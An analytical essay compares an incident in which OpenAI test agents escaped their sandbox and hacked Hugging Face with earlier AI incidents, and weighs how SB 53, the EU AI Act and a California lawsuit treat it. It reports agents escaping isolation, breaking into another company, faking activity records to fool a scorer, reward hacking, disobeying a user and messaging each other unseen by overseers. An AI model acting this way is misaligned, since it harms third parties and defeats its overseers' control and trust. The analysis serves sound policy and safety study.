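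- Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. People chose the targets, and groups of Claude agents did most of the work. This was misuse by criminals or spies.
- In the attempt on Summer Yue's emails in February 2026, an agent disobeyed its user.
- In April 2026 a researcher dared Mythos, an Anthropic model then at an early stage, to escape from a closed system and send a message. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how it succeeded and then went further, finding a way onto the wider internet. This was a test of escape skills that went beyond the request.
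- An OpenAI agent had the task of recreating a software package. It exploited a flaw in its testing interface, copied the original package and received a high reward. This was cheating on a test.

OpenAI published the last example only in August, so an outsider could not have used it when news of the break-in first came out.

The choice of questions is partly subjective. After the attack, METR listed what investigators should find out about such incidents, including which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether different copies of a model colluded, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The first and third are easy to turn into yes-or-no questions. Safeguards are harder to code from the outside, so the table leaves them out. The answers are illustrative and did not come from any database's annotators.

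| Question | Hugging Face (new) | Spying campaign | Yue's emails | Mythos escape | Copied package |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did people ask for the break-in or escape? | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Was the main model unreleased? | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did the AI get out of an isolated environment? | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Did it break into another organisation's systems? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
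| Was it trying to cheat on a test? | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Did it carry on after a person told it to stop? | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Did many agents cooperate? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

### The distances

The table compares equal weights with inverse-variance weights, which use FINDER and SHYSTER's formula and depend on the answers in the four past cases. The first two questions each have two "yes" and two "no" answers, which gives them a weight of 4. Each of the other questions has only one "yes" and gets a weight of 5.33.

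| Past case | Equal weights | Equal weights, without cooperation | Inverse variance | Inverse variance, without cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied package | 3 | 2 | 16.00 | 10.67 |
| Spying campaign | 4 | 4 | 18.67 | 18.67 |
| Mythos escape | 4 | 3 | 20.00 | 14.67 |
| Yue's emails | 6 | 5 | 30.67 | 25.33 |

The copied package is the nearest case in every column, so removing the question about cooperation doesn't change the answer. I expected that question to matter more, since cooperation between hundreds of agents is the most striking thing about the attack.

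Three of the four past cases have a "no" for cooperation, so dropping that question brings all three closer by the same amount. Dropping it could change the result only if the spying campaign had been nearest.

Whether people asked for the break-in matters much more. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, but KQED points out that it had not told them to leave the test environment or attack another company, so the table has a "no". Someone who thinks a hacking test amounts to asking for hacking would enter "yes". With inverse-variance weights, the spying campaign then becomes the nearest case, at a distance of 14.67, and the copied package moves out to 20. Cooperation does matter in this version, because without it the Mythos escape is nearest, at 10.67.

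The weights also matter to someone who cares mainly about victims. If the question about breaking into another organisation counts for more than 2 and every other question counts for 1, the spying campaign is the nearest case. A regulator could easily defend that weight, but an engineer looking for the cause could easily reject it.

The choice of past cases can also change which one is nearest. KQED mentions another unreleased OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI disclosed that incident the day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. KQED doesn't say why the model did this. If it was trying to cheat on a test, its case differs from the new one on only two questions and becomes the nearest when all questions are weighted equally. If it wasn't, its case differs on three questions and ties with the copied package.

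The copied package is a good guide to the new incident's cause but a poor guide to its severity. OpenAI's own analysis puts both events under "reward hacking", its term for completing a task in an unintended way to get a higher score, and the company now trains models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. But copying a software package inside a test harmed no outside company, whereas the new incident put intruders on Hugging Face's servers. Under the *a fortiori* model, at least, a lenient rating for the copied package would not require a lenient rating here, because escaping, breaking into another company and cooperating all make the new case worse.

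### California's definition

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The table uses the Labor Code's definition of that term, as reproduced by FindLaw. The reporting duty is in the Business and Professions Code, which has its own definition, so its exact wording could matter in a close case.

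| What counts | The July facts |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or takes a model's weights without authorisation, causing death, injury or property loss | OpenAI's account mentions no theft or alteration of weights |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Far below the threshold |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but neither account reports any injury |
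| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

The threshold for a catastrophic risk is high. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* summarises it as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

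Applying the first three rows takes very little judgment. The third row, for example, applies only if somebody dies or gets hurt, however closely the incident resembles a catastrophe in other ways.

The fourth row is harder to judge. Agents faked parts of their own activity records, which looks like deception, but METR found that the faking was aimed at an automated scorer and that the agents never wrote about fooling people. OpenAI runs the scorer, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether this counts as deceiving the developer. The exception for evaluations is also unclear. KQED reads it as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the Labor Code wording seems narrower. It excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit software. Someone would then have to decide whether the behaviour showed a "materially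 increased" catastrophic risk. OpenAI would find it awkward to deny that it did, because the company has called the attack a "warning shot" about loss of control.

State officials decided that the law did not require a report. A deputy director of the emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. METR published its findings about the faked records 16 days after the hearing. The office has since said that SB 53 isn't meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company, but that doesn't answer the question about deception.

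The 15-day deadline makes this harder still. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, so a report would have been due by about 4 August. By then, METR's investigators had spent only two days at the company. A developer could honestly conclude by the deadline that no deception had occurred, then find evidence of it later.

If OpenAI had filed a report, it would have had to explain why the incident qualified and say whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the provision reproduced by Counsel Stack. Members of the public can file reports too, so Hugging Face could have filed one. The reasons given in a report would be more useful as a precedent than a database label, but the law does not require a company to give reasons when it decides that an incident does not qualify.

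A definition can also turn out to be too narrow. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believes his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered the attack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI has also asked for a stronger law. Legislators can change the definition in public and for future cases, whereas changing SHYSTER's list of past cases would have altered its weights without a vote.

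### The European definition

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a broader definition. A "serious incident" is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Nobody was hurt, as far as the two accounts show, and Hugging Face cut the agents off, so the first two outcomes seem not to apply. The third might apply if the private data included personal information about people in the EU. The fourth depends on whether the cost of investigating and repairing compromised servers counts as serious harm to property. These are ordinary legal questions, and a European court could answer them without looking for a similar AI incident.

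The Act may not apply at all, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the model that drove the attack was for internal use only. But OpenAI also reports that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. If OpenAI was already offering GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU, the exemption is harder to rely on.

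The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which OpenAI has signed, fits the facts better. Companies that follow it send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and the code lists cyberattacks as an example of such a breach. The code is voluntary, though, and "serious" still needs interpreting.

The same attack fell below California's threshold, according to state officials, while a European regulator could reasonably want a report. The outcomes differ because legislators chose to count different harms. A nearest-case search can't reproduce that difference, because the facts of the attack are the same in both places, so its distance from every past case is too.

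Under both approaches, it is hard to decide how to describe what OpenAI asked its agents to do. In the distance table, that description decides whether the nearest case is cheating or spying. Under SB 53, a similar question decides whether the exception for evaluations applies. With a written definition, a lawyer can see where the dispute lies and argue about the words, while in the table the dispute appears only as one "no" among 35 answers.

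### What OpenAI could have foreseen

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. OpenAI can still contest these allegations in court.

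To establish foreseeability, the state needs to show that OpenAI knew enough to expect something of this kind. The state can use the company's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, its internal policies and the signs it allegedly ignored or missed in the preceding weeks. Unlike in a nearest-case search, the state can do this without an earlier incident that had the same result.

Those signs include a past case much closer than any of the four in the table. According to OpenAI, agents in training began leaving each other messages on 12 May and got onto the internet on 26 May. One of its teams noticed both in late May. In early July the agents' heavy use brought down the software service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board. But the leaders handling that response didn't know about the board or understand its significance, and the hacking tests resumed.

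On the same seven questions, the events of May and June probably differ from the July attack only in whether the agents broke into another organisation. With equal weights, that is a distance of 1, compared with 3 for the copied package. The distance could even be zero, since Mission Local cites a September Reuters report that tied OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. Nobody searching public records in July could have found either event, but OpenAI's staff had seen the first one.

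It is debatable whether the earlier activity was a past case or the start of the same incident. The answer affects how many records a database editor creates. It matters much less for foreseeability, because an early stage of the same failure can still serve as a warning.

OpenAI's later tests also help the state's argument. The company found that its existing monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these evaluations. It also found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the setup and instructions used in ChatGPT. Both figures may overstate the benefit, because OpenAI already knew what to look for, but they still suggest that precautions were available.

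The California Attorney General and OpenAI disagree about who noticed first. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI wrote in August that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, which led the company to connect its agents to the attack the next day and notify Hugging Face. In both versions, the agents operated for several days without the company knowing what they had done.

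The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) summarises OpenAI's reply that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab". If that is right, it may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors. But it is a weak answer on foreseeability, because labs should expect a problem they all face.

Later incidents are less useful as evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen in July. Four days before the state sued, several advocacy groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists an attempted attack on a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. These came to light after the Hugging Face attack, so they show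 a continuing danger and would count as warnings if another incident occurred.

The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has refused to give details of all of them. Any of these incidents that the company knew about before 8 July would be evidence that it had notice, and some may be more similar to the Hugging Face attack than anything in a public database.
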